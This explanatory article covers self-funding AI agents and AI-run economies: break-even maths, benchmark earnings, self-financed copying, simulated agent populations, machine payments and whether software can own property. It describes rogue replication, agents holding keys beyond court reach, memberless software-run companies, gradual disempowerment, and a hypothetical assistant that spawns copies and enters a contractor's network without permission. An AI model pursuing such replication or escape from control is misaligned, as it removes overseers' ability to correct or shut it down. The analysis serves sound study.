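# Self-funding AI and AI-run economies: how they could arise and whether they would last

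## What it means for AI to fund itself or run an economy

An AI system funds itself when it earns enough money to cover its running costs. An AI-run economy is an economy, or a large part of one, in which AI systems do most of the work, make most of the business decisions or hold much of the wealth. Economists, computer scientists, lawyers and writers on AI risk have all discussed the idea, but they often mean different things by it.

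People and companies still pay for AI agents, which are programs that are built around a language model and can browse the web, write code and use online services. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls today's agents resource-dependent because a human operator supplies their accounts and their compute (the chips, power and computing time needed to train or run AI systems). Each scenario below starts with that dependence weakening, for a single agent or for a whole industry.

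### Four conditions that can come apart

Writers on the subject often run four conditions together.

1. An agent covers its bills. A self-funding agent is one whose expected income covers its running costs without a human sponsor.
2. An AI sector finances its own growth. The income of chipmakers, data centres, AI developers and robot makers pays for replacing worn-out equipment and for building more.
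3. AI controls production decisions. AI systems settle what a business makes, what it charges, whom it hires and where it invests.
4. AI owns wealth. The proceeds belong to an AI system, in law or because no person can get at them.

Qu and colleagues give a simple test for the first condition. Over some period, such as a day or a week, expected revenue must at least equal operating cost, E[R] ≥ C. Operating cost includes inference (running a trained model on a task), outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Training the model is not counted as a separate cost, so an agent can pass the test while the company that trained its model loses money on every customer.

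That gap is one reason to treat the sector's finances separately. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) also distinguish technical self-replication from financial self-sustenance. Machines might be able to build more machines while workers' savings still partly fund the next factory. They use "breakaway" for the point at which savings from capital and automated labour cover the investment needed to continue automation, with no savings from wages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a looser feedback loop, in which better AI raises output, the extra output pays for more training compute, and the compute yields better AI. This loop runs through the output of the whole economy, so it could proceed quickly without the AI sector covering its own costs.

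Control is harder to observe than revenue. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) point out in *The Agentic Economy* that a firm may use AI tools everywhere and hand over no important decisions. Their indicators cover investment, adoption, robots and electricity use, which they say do not measure full delegation. There are no consistent worldwide data yet on which tasks firms delegate or how often people override the results.

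*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents hold their own cryptographic wallets (accounts that anyone with the secret key can control), own assets and make binding agreements. Because this is a proposal for the future, it is not evidence that agents own much today.

A business can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose a pension fund owns a shop and an AI system manages it, choosing the stock, setting the prices and placing the orders. In a typical month the shop has £5,000 left after paying for goods, rent and wages. The AI system costs £2,000 and the other £3,000 goes to the fund. The AI system controls the shop, and the shop earns enough to pay for it, but the system owns nothing and the profit supports retired people. If trade falls off and only £1,000 is left before paying for the AI system, the fund must put in £1,000 a month to keep the system running.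 The system then still controls the shop, but the shop no longer earns enough to pay for it. Nobody can tell from the shop's accounts in either month whether the AI sector finances its own growth, because the system's supplier may be using investors' money to sell it below cost.

The remaining combinations need only small changes. An agent that sells translations at a price its owner fixes can earn more than it costs and decide nothing about the business. Chipmakers and AI developers could pay for all their expansion out of profits under entirely human boards and shareholders. And if the pension fund put the shop into some legal arrangement that reserved the profits for a piece of software, while a human manager ran the counter, AI would own wealth without controlling production. (Whether any legal system would allow this is a separate matter.)

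Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes software that gathers articles from the web, emails them to subscribers as a newsletter, collects payments and carries out its contracts automatically. If the record of who owns it disappeared, nothing in the software would make it stop. The newsletter would then cover its bills with no identifiable human owner and no human manager, but the software would not necessarily own the money. Fagan, a law professor, would prefer that the first person to take custody of such a system become its owner.

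Much of the published evidence is only about whether AI does the work. A high rate of automation doesn't show whether AI also decides what to produce or owns the proceeds.

### Three families of scenario

In some scenarios, independent agents live on their earnings. An agent sells services online, receives payment into a wallet it controls, rents computing power with the money and starts copies of itself elsewhere. Lawyers discussed parts of this idea early. Fagan cites a 2014 article by Shawn Bayern on "independently wealthy software" and a 2023 column by the economist Tyler Cowen on agents that create further agents and pay no tax. Qu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, think self-sustaining agents are possible in the near term, but concede that there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions.

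Another family of scenarios concerns AI-run companies, in which AI makes the routine and strategic decisions, whoever owns them. In these scenarios, companies that keep people in charge of decisions are slower or more expensive to run, so they lose ground to competitors that don't. The best-known early version is *Ascended Economy?*, a Slate Star Codex post by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. He credits the philosopher Nick Land as its inspiration and ends by doubting that the future will look like this. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, developed the idea into a story called the Production Web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Academic researchers have since taken it up, including Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and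 the state in small steps.

AI could also run an automated industrial sector that reproduces itself. Robots under AI control would mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots and build factories, power plants and chip plants. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Mainstream growth theorists also study what happens once machines can substitute for workers in nearly every task. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year. AI companies also employ economists to study these questions. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Alex Imas, Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, about the division of income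 and the risk of a collapse in demand.

The three families depend on different conditions. Independent agents have to cover their bills and keep control of their money. For a company to be AI-run, AI has to control it, but human shareholders can still receive all the dividends. A self-reproducing industry needs machines that can do the physical work and finance for its growth, but the machines don't have to own anything. Evidence for one family is therefore weak evidence for the others. For example, a million agents that each made a few pounds of profit a week would be new in law but would add almost nothing to national income.

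### Capital, saving, and hammers and hands

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel use "capital" to mean everything productive besides labour, such as the chair and scissors in a barber's shop or the equipment in a factory. A data centre is also capital. Saving is income that people or companies do not spend on consumption. Economists use "investment" to mean spending on new capital, including replacements for old capital. Unless a country borrows from abroad, its investment has to come out of its saving, because the steel and labour used to build a power station cannot also be used to make things that people consume this year.

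Workers help finance automation, because some of what they save through pensions and bank deposits is spent on building machines. If the machines then reduce total wages, automation shrinks one of its own sources of finance. Whether the loss matters depends on how much saving comes from other incomes. One such income comes from what Edhan and Hellman call artificial labour, which is AI or robot capacity that does work people would otherwise do but that investors can build, own and accumulate like capital. Its earnings go to its owners, who can reinvest them.

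The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. Trammell and Patel report that it has moved between 20 and 40 per cent in developed countries. Whether it rises or falls as capital accumulates depends on how well capital can replace labour. In their example of hammers and hands, someone with two hands gets little from a third hammer. As hammers multiply, each one earns less, while the hands that can use them become more valuable. If the earnings of each hammer fall fast enough, hammer owners as a group receive a smaller share of income even though they own more hammers. Economists call two inputs gross complements if accumulating one lowers its share of income, and gross substitutes if accumulating one raises its share.

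A small calculation illustrates the difference. An economy has an output of 1,000, of which 300 goes to capital and 700 to wages. Its capital then doubles while the number of workers stays fixed. The results, which are rounded, come from a standard textbook production function. The last two columns differ only in the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is 0.5 in the complements case and 2 in the substitutes case, values chosen for illustration on either side of the dividing line of 1.

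| | Before | Capital doubled, gross complements | Capital doubled, gross substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 1,176 | 1,264 |
| Income of capital owners | 300 | 208 | 477 |
| Wages | 700 | 969 | 787 |
| Capital share | 30% | 18% | 38% |

Wages rise in both cases. "Gross substitutes" concerns shares of income, and a rising capital share does not by itself mean that workers are poorer. It does mean that owners of capital have more to reinvest and that the process need not slow down on its own.

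Most evidence suggests that capital and labour have been complements in the past, though the economist Thomas Piketty has argued otherwise. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They expect advanced AI and robotics to change this, because once machines can supply the labour that other machines need, adding more machines no longer runs into a shortage of workers.

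The forecast depends on how complete the automation is. If some important goods still require people, labour remains a bottleneck, an input or task that limits total output because it cannot expand quickly. Trammell and Patel accept that demand for workers would then soar and labour's share of income could rise. But Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that every canonical model of automation and growth sends labour's share towards zero once automation goes far enough, though some commentators dispute the argument.

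### Economic lock-in

Economic lock-in is a state in which AI's economic role persists because reversing it has become impossible or too costly, even if most people want it reversed. Widespread use alone is not a sign of lock-in, since people may keep using AI because they like the results. Lock-in is also a matter of degree, because reversal would cost less for a country that has kept trained staff and working alternatives than for one that has let them go.

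Lock-in differs from market dominance by one company. If a court broke up a firm that sold 90% of all AI services, hospitals and warehouses would still depend on AI. An economy could also be locked in with thousands of AI companies competing. The Production Web has no monopolist, but in one version of the story governments find no way to shut it down short of civil war against the companies and the people who rely on them.

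Lock-in also differs from a violent takeover. A takeover requires AI systems that seek control and can overpower the people who resist, whereas lock-in could arise from a long run of lawful purchases, each sensible for the buyer. Kulveit and colleagues think an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence is possible without coordinated power-seeking by AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether gradual accounts of this kind hold together. It examines the mechanisms behind two of them, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that such scenarios share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI takeover, economic concentration, first-mover advantages and the locking-in of a regime's values as separate dangers. Keeping them separate seems right, if only because the remedies differ. For example, competition law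 can deal with a dominant seller but can do little for a country that can no longer run its power grid without AI.

Each of these scenarios raises two questions. The first is whether the economy can sustain itself, meaning that it can keep its income, finance, materials and customers without continual outside support. The second is whether people could still change course if they wanted to. Answering one question does not settle the other. For example, an AI sector that needed a steady inflow of workers' savings could not sustain itself, but it might still be very hard to unwind if a country's payrolls and food deliveries ran through it.

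## When an AI agent can pay its own costs and buy more copies

### The success rate an agent needs

Whether an agent can cover its costs with freelance work depends mainly on what a job pays, what an attempt costs and how often clients accept the result. Qu and colleagues propose a break-even test in which expected revenue must cover operating costs. Given the pay per job and the cost per attempt, this test gives the minimum success rate the agent needs.

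In a hypothetical example, a job pays $40 and the platform that lists it keeps 10%. The agent receives $36 if the client accepts the work and nothing otherwise. Each attempt costs $6 for running the model, outside tools, a rented server and payment fees. If the agent succeeds with probability p, it earns $36 × p per attempt on average, so it breaks even when one attempt in six succeeds, or about 17%. This rate already accounts for retries, because an agent that keeps trying until the client is satisfied would need six attempts on average, and those cost the same $36 it receives for the job.

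The threshold is sensitive to the price. If competition cuts the price from $40 to $10, the agent keeps $9 and needs a success rate of about 67%, even though the agent itself is no worse.

Finding a job also costs money, and Qu and colleagues' formula has no separate term for that cost. Suppose that writing a bid uses 50 cents' worth of computing and that one bid in 20 wins. The agent then spends an average of $10 on bids for each job it wins. If it gets one attempt per job, it now needs a success rate of 44% on the $40 job, and it loses money on the $10 job even if it never fails.

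An agent needs a reserve as well as a profit, because it can pass the test on average and still go broke. Leaving bidding aside, an agent with a 20% success rate on the $40 job makes an average profit of $1.20 per attempt. If it starts with $60, it can afford ten attempts, and there is about an 11% chance that all ten fail.

### Longer jobs and the cost of checking them

Bigger jobs pay more, but agents tend to fail at them more often. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a job, so its success rate falls with the job's length in the same way as radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would complete half of the jobs that take a skilled person ten hours, a quarter of those that take 20 hours and about 6% of those that take 40. Ord based the model on test results, mostly for software tasks, from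 the research organisation METR. Gus Hamilton later reanalysed the data and found that a model in which the hourly risk of failure falls as the agent gets further into a job may fit just as well.

Whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant or falls as a job goes on matters a good deal for long jobs. The table below uses an invented agent with a half-life of ten hours. For each hour a person would have needed, the agent charges $50 and each attempt costs it $5. Clients pay only for work they accept. Under constant risk, the success rate is 0.5 to the power t/T, where t is the job's length and T is the half-life. The falling-risk columns first raise t/T to the power 0.7, which is within the range Hamilton estimated for leading models.

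| Job length | Price | Success rate, constant risk | Average profit per attempt | Success rate, falling risk | Average profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $500 | 50% | $200 | 50% | $200 |
| 20 hours | $1,000 | 25% | $150 | 32% | $224 |
| 40 hours | $2,000 | 6% | −$75 | 16% | $121 |
| 80 hours | $4,000 | 0.4% | −$384 | 5% | −$195 |

Under constant risk, the longest job worth taking is T × log₂(w/c), where T is the agent's half-life, w is the price per hour and c is the cost per hour. With a half-life of ten hours and a w/c of 10, the limit is about 33 hours, or about 56 if the risk falls instead of staying constant. Better reliability raises the 33-hour limit more than cheaper computing does. Doubling the half-life doubles the limit to about 66 hours, while halving the agent's costs adds only one half-life, which raises it to about 43.

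The table also leaves out the cost of checking the work, as if clients would do it for free. Few clients would keep checking for an agent whose work is bad three times out of four, so someone usually has to check it before it reaches them. If a human reviewer charges $50 an hour and spends one hour on every five hours of job length, review adds $10 to the $5 of computing for each hour of the job. The longest profitable job then drops from 33 hours to 17 under constant risk, or from 56 to 22 under falling risk. If computing then became free, the limit under constant risk would rise only to 23 hours, because the reviewer would still have to be paid.

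Checking lets an agent break a long job into pieces. One attempt at a 40-hour job costs $600, including a review. If the risk of failure is constant over time, one attempt in 16 succeeds, so each success costs $9,600, against a price of $2,000. If the agent instead splits the job into four ten-hour pieces and has each one reviewed before moving on, it needs about eight attempts at $150 each, or $1,200, and the job becomes profitable. This works only if the reviewer can tell that one piece is right before the rest exists. Software often comes with automatic tests that make this quick and cheap. A design whose faults appear only when somebody uses it is much harder to check in stages.

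### Falling prices and rising bills

Suppliers of AI models usually charge by the token, a short fragment of text that the model reads or writes. The price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished job, because models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running AI models on standard tests over several years and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3, and hardware and economic forces such as competition accounted for the rest. The pace is uncertain. For a set of graduate-level science questions, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the algorithmic factor at 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and the hardware factor at about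 1.3.

A fivefold fall like this would cut the cost of the $6 attempt in the first example to $1.20, and the $10 job would then need a success rate of 13% instead of 67%.

But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning. At the low end of that range, the $6 attempt would cost $18 a year later, and the agent would need to succeed half the time on the $40 job. At the high end, the attempt would cost $108, so the agent would lose money even if it always succeeded.

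Both trends can hold at once. An agent that keeps selling work of last year's quality pays the falling price, while an agent whose customers expect the best available work pays the rising one. Which trend matters more depends on the customers, who will probably become more demanding as better work becomes common.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how far token prices and task prices can diverge. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for it as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra used about a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so the cost per task stayed about level while the score rose by two points. On Artificial Analysis' broader index, the score did not change and the cost rose, because the higher price outweighed the saving in tokens. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was defending an expensive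 product when he argued that customers want to know the price per task, but he seems right (Engadget, *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*).

For an agent that has to support itself, the useful figure would be the cost per accepted job, rather than per task, compared with what the job pays, because a client may reject finished work. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive tests measure revenue and cost together. They also note that running costs vary widely. Some agent software uses tokens very heavily, while the developer of one cheap model, MiniMax M2.5, reports a cost of about a dollar an hour in some configurations.

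### What agents have earned so far

The best evidence on whether clients would accept an agent's work comes from the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it with Scale AI, a data company. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the design. The index has 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and about $633, because a few projects are very large. The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare this with the professional's work, and the agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good.

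In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half of the failures involved poor quality, and over a third involved incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early. Scores have since risen quickly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave a top score of 16.1% in July 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives a top score of 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Scale Labs lists no score for GPT-6 Astra, so the current best may be higher.

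The table gives a rough estimate of earnings, found by multiplying each of these success rates by the average project price and taking off 10% for a platform fee. The last column shows the most the testers let each agent spend on a project.

| Agent | Success rate | Average income per project attempted | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $14 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $36 | $50 |
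| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $47 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $90 | $150 |

Income is below the spending limit in every row. For the three newer models, the testers chose limits that not too many projects would reach, so average spending was lower and some agents may have earned slightly more than they spent. But the estimate generously assumes that the agent won every job it wanted, charged human prices, and did as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. If the accepted projects typically paid the median price of $200, Fable 5's average income would be only $28.

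An agent could do much better by taking only the jobs it is good at. Scale Labs found that early successes clustered in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. An agent that sold only sound effects might have a success rate far above 16%.

It would also help to hold back bad work before the client saw it, but AI systems are not yet good at spotting it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models. The judge then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. An agent that relied on this judge would deliver nearly two bad jobs for every good one, even if the judge never turned down good work. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model behind the picture was malformed. To catch that, a judge has to inspect the 3D model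 in the right software. Having a second AI criticise the work and send it back for revision does improve the results, but automatic checking cannot replace a human reviewer.

The half-life model fits these projects badly. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents still can't do some tasks that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but current models finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours. The limits on job length in the earlier example are therefore more plausible for software than for freelance work in general, though both require paying for checking.

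The index also leaves out a large part of running a business. It excludes projects that require direct contact with clients, and agents don't have to find customers or collect payment. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on tests of this kind would not show that AI could automate a digital profession from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

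One AI agent that tried to cover its own costs seems to have failed because it found too few customers. The blogger samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, claims to be an AI agent with a budget of $30 a day. It needed a $50 contract every 40 hours to cover that budget, but its only income in 79 days was $50 for building a bot, about 2% of what it had spent. Two publishing platforms closed its accounts, one marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and another produced no work. This is an unverified anecdote, and a better agent might have earned more.

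Qu and colleagues cite a more successful case, an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. They do not give the agent's costs, so it is unclear whether it made a profit.

### Copying as an investment

An agent with a profit can spend it on copies of itself. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence:

- **Level 1.** The agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its money and accounts.
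- **Level 2.** The agent covers its own costs. It still runs on one host, so it stops if the host closes its account, however much money it has.
- **Level 3.** The agent pays for new copies, and they appear faster than anyone removes them.
- **Level 4.** The agent also revises its own strategy and code as markets and platforms change.

The evidence on earnings so far is about whether agents can reach Level 2. In 2024, METR described a dangerous form of the later levels called "rogue replication", in which agents outside human control earn money, use it to buy compute and run more copies of themselves.

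Software costs almost nothing to duplicate, but each copy needs a server, access to a model and money to cover its costs until customers pay. Launching a copy is therefore an investment. Suppose a copy costs $200 to launch and makes $5 a day after running costs. It earns back its launch cost in 40 days. If every copy puts all its profit into launching more copies, the population grows by 2.5% a day and doubles in about 28 days. One agent would become about a thousand in 280 days and about a million in 560.

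Growth would be slower if an owner took some of the money. Qu and colleagues expect that early agents of this kind would probably share their earnings with their developers, because this would give developers a reason to launch them. If the developer took half of the profit, the population would double about every 56 days.

Copies also fail or get removed. If they last 60 days on average, about one in 60 disappears each day, so growth falls from 2.5% a day to about 0.8% and the population takes 83 days to double. If they last only 40 days, each copy earns just enough to launch one replacement, and the population stops growing. In general, the daily growth rate is the daily profit divided by the launch cost, minus one divided by the average lifetime in days. Small changes in profit or lifetime can turn rapid growth into decline.

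The profit is unlikely to stay at $5. Suppose each copy takes in $36 a day and spends $31. A 14% fall in prices would then wipe out the profit. The copies all offer the same services, so their growing numbers would tend to push prices down that far. A million copies would need customers to spend about $13 billion a year. They would also need a lot of compute, and would bid up its price if supply was tight. Exponential growth is a reasonable description only of the early stage, when the population is tiny compared with its market.

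### Two simulated populations

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) tests self-financed copying in a simulation. The agents make decisions using fixed rules rather than a language model. Each one runs on a rented server, distributes freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every 12 hours it checks its finances and may extend its lease or pay for a new server. The researchers ran the real program, but with a private copy of the Bitcoin network, a simulated server market and no customers.

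In one run, the first server started with €10,000 and had no further income. The fleet grew to 33 servers, all launched within 25 days, and no servers were left by day 153. At €3.27 per server per day, the money paid for about 3,060 days of server time in total. Copying only made the fleet use up that time sooner.

In another run, the researchers paid the servers an income of ten times the rent. About half of each payment never arrived because the simulated network dropped transactions, but the servers still received roughly five times what they needed. The researchers cut off the income whenever the fleet reached 60 servers and restored it when the number fell to 40. The fleet survived for all 510 days of the run, although half of its servers lasted 60 days or less. Servers that kept smaller reserves multiplied about 50% faster while they had income, and they did not die faster when it stopped.

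This shows that the copying process can work when there is plenty of money. Dogariu and Pouwelse say clearly that they did not test whether the money would come in. At their rents, users would have to pay about €241 a month for each terabyte the fleet stored.

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) made agents earn their own upkeep in an invented currency called energy. They ran 24 small worlds for 25 simulated days each, with six agents per world built on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and spent 3 units a day, plus 0.08 for every call to its model. In most of the worlds, an agent dropped out when its balance reached zero. Agents could earn energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles, of which there were three a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

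In the 12 main worlds, the agents earned 944 units and were charged about 3,840. Their income covered about a quarter of their costs, and their starting balances paid for most of the rest. The available work was worth enough to cover the charges, since the three daily puzzles were worth 70 units and the charges for six agents averaged about 29 units a day. But the agents submitted only 89 answers across the 12 worlds, 62 of them correct. Zhang and Shang chose the prices, so the shortfall doesn't indicate what real computing would cost, but it does show that agents can run out of money in a market with enough paid work to support them all.

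Zhang and Shang mainly wanted to know whether the agents would start to trade and help one another. In a separate test world with no paid work, the agents talked and held elections but never transferred any energy. In the main worlds they made 86 transfers, some of them to agents about to run out. Of 34 such rescues, 30 kept the recipient going past the next daily charge. Such sharing works like insurance and could help a group of agents through a bad week, but it cannot save a group that earns a quarter of what it spends.

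### Competition from legal AI services

The main objection to this scenario is that an independent agent would have to compete with ordinary AI companies. Its customers can usually rent the same model themselves. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review by early testers, describes Astra in its headline as an AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. An independent agent that used Astra would pay the same token prices as everyone else, plus the cost of its server, its bids and its failures. A company can also offer refunds, sign contracts and accept liability, and it may have investors who will cover its losses for years.

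Recent figures from freelance platforms support the objection. According to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Clients who used to pay for a short translation or a poster now often make one themselves with an AI tool. The data firm Vollna counted 32% fewer writing projects and 20% fewer translation projects on Upwork in 2025. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, but average pay per contract fell by 13%. An agent with no reviews would have to start with projects for beginners, which fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026.

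Other work may hold up better. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has an interest in the subject, but the finding is plausible, since clients who can do the small jobs themselves will tend to hire people for the large ones. Large projects would suit an agent that could complete them, but they tend to need more checking and more contact with the client, where independent agents look weakest.

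The objection is not decisive, because many people would rather buy a finished logo than learn to use the software, and an agent could serve a niche too small to interest a company. It could also run a freely available model on a rented machine and avoid the large developers' prices. But competitors can do the same, so the agent is unlikely to gain a lasting advantage. The objection also applies only to lawful trade, because legal AI services do not compete with fraud.

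An independent agent does have one advantage over a company, because it may have no owner to pay. A company will eventually leave a business that earns no return for its shareholders, but an agent that exactly covers its costs can carry on indefinitely, so it could survive in markets that companies had abandoned as unprofitable. But an agent that only breaks even has nothing to spend on copies, so a population of such agents would shrink as its members failed.

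## Whether an AI system can own money and property

An agent that earns money needs somewhere to keep it, but it can spend the money without owning it. A cashier who knows the combination to a shop's safe can take out the cash, which still belongs to the shop. An AI agent with access to an account is in a similar position.

### Control without ownership

The computers that process payments from a cryptographic wallet check only whether each payment was signed with the right secret key, so a program can use a key as easily as a person can. If a developer gives an agent a key and keeps a copy, both can spend the money, but only the agent can spend it if the agent generates the key and nobody else sees it.

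If only the agent holds the key to its bitcoin, control can be completely separate from ownership. Suppose a court rules that the money belongs to the developer. The court could order a bank to pay out a deposit, but no one has enough control over the Bitcoin network to carry out such an order. The developer would own money that only the agent could spend.

An agent has less control over its money if it keeps it in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can freeze the coins at any address.

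### Payments between machines

The x402 standard lets a program pay for something on the web as part of the request for it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed the standard and named it after the web's 402 error code, "Payment Required", which engineers reserved in the 1990s. For example, when an agent requests a forecast from a paid weather service, the service replies with the 402 code, a price and an address to pay. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin and resends its request with the payment attached. According to BlockEden.xyz's *x402 Protocol* (2026), the payment then settles on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and the service sends the forecast. The agent needs no card number and no account with the service.

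Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user signs a digital mandate that records what the agent may buy and within what limits, and the seller can check the mandate before taking the order. AP2 therefore assumes that the agent acts for a user. The x402 protocol, which BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes as one way to settle a payment under AP2, works the same way whether or not the agent acts for anyone.

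These systems have powerful backers but little trade so far. The Linux Foundation (2026), which now oversees x402, listed 40 member organisations in July 2026, including Visa, Mastercard and Google. But Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which uses data from the analytics firm Artemis, counts only about $15.0 million in x402 payments between May 2025 and 21 April 2026, after removing known test and sham trades. There were 109.6 million transactions, averaging about 14 cents each. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, which doesn't match its own totals. The Machine Payments Protocol, a newer standard from Stripe and Tempo, handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

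Forkast's *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code* reports a later and higher count of over 200 million transactions by June 2026, but adds that Artemis classed more than 95% of the activity as signalling between machines instead of trade between buyers and sellers. At $31 a day per agent, $15 million would run about 1,300 agents for a year, and much of that money presumably came from people whose agents were shopping for them.

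Identity checks limit an AI agent's access to ordinary finance. US banks must verify who their customers are, so an agent can use a bank account only if a person or company has opened it. Large cryptocurrency exchanges also check identities before converting coins into dollars. An agent could avoid the checks by earning stablecoins and buying only from sellers that accept them, but this would confine it to a small part of the economy. The law requires these checks, but the technology could work without them. Fagan cites Shawn Bayern's point that a bank could offer an account with no name attached, which anyone who knew the passcode could use.

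### An agent that works for an owner

Most agents that handle money do so for a person or a company, and their legal position is then fairly simple in theory. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons. An agent therefore cannot own what it earns, and nobody can sue it. Any surplus belongs to the owner, who can also switch the agent off. Anyone the agent harms has to sue the owner, or perhaps the developer.

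Visa concedes that if a malicious instruction redirects an AI agent's spending, it is unclear whether the user, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant should be held responsible.

Sometimes nobody can tell whose agent did the harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant launches 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and each of the remaining ones offers an excuse.

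### Companies without people

A company is a legal person, so software that controls a company can use the company's rights without having any of its own. Limited liability companies (LLCs) suit this purpose well. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but an LLC's owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like in a private contract called the operating agreement. The contract can commit the company to follow a particular program's decisions. As long as the members stay, they own the profits and can close the company, and anyone the company harms can sue it for what it owns.

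Bayern, a law professor, argued in 2014 that an LLC can continue without members. Under his proposal, a founder would set up an LLC, sign an operating agreement that puts a program in charge, give the company some money and resign as its only member. The company would then hold property in its own name with no human owner. Under a model statute that many US states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern's argument depends on reading this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, and other lawyers dispute that reading.

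If Bayern is right, the surplus belongs only to the company. People can sue the company but can recover only what it owns. No member can vote to close it, so a court or the state that registered it would have to. States usually dissolve companies that stop filing reports or paying fees, but a competent program would presumably keep doing both.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, treated Bayern's argument as a warning in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He expects software-controlled companies to do best in crime, because the police would have nobody to arrest. He also doubts that any one government could stop them. US states often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company that one state rejects can move to another that wants the fees.

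### Income after the owner has gone

An autonomous system can also lose its owner by accident, or because the owner wants to avoid tax. Cowen thinks nobody owns an agent that another agent created without instructions from a person. Fagan would assign an owner wherever possible. For a system traceable to its creator, he would apply the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf, so the creator would own the system's income too. He would apply the same doctrine to an untraceable program on a server that only one person or company uses. If the program runs on a large cloud provider's machines, he would give it to the first person to gain decrypted access and take custody. Until someone does, the program has no owner to tax or sue, and the hosting company may be the only one able to shut it down.

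Fagan worries mainly that ownerless systems would undercut companies that pay tax. Suppose that preparing a tax return costs $24 and that a company wants $4 of profit on each one after paying tax at 21%. It has to charge about $29.06, while an untaxed system could make the same profit at $28. That 4% price advantage would help the system but would probably not drive taxpaying companies out of business. A system with no owner would have a larger advantage if it needed no profit, because it could then charge $24.

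Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty for taking over a system when doing so costs more than it is worth. But a bounty does not help if the only key to the money is inside an encrypted program that nobody can open. The hosting company could shut the program down, but then nobody could ever spend the money.

### A-corps and Delaware's draft bill

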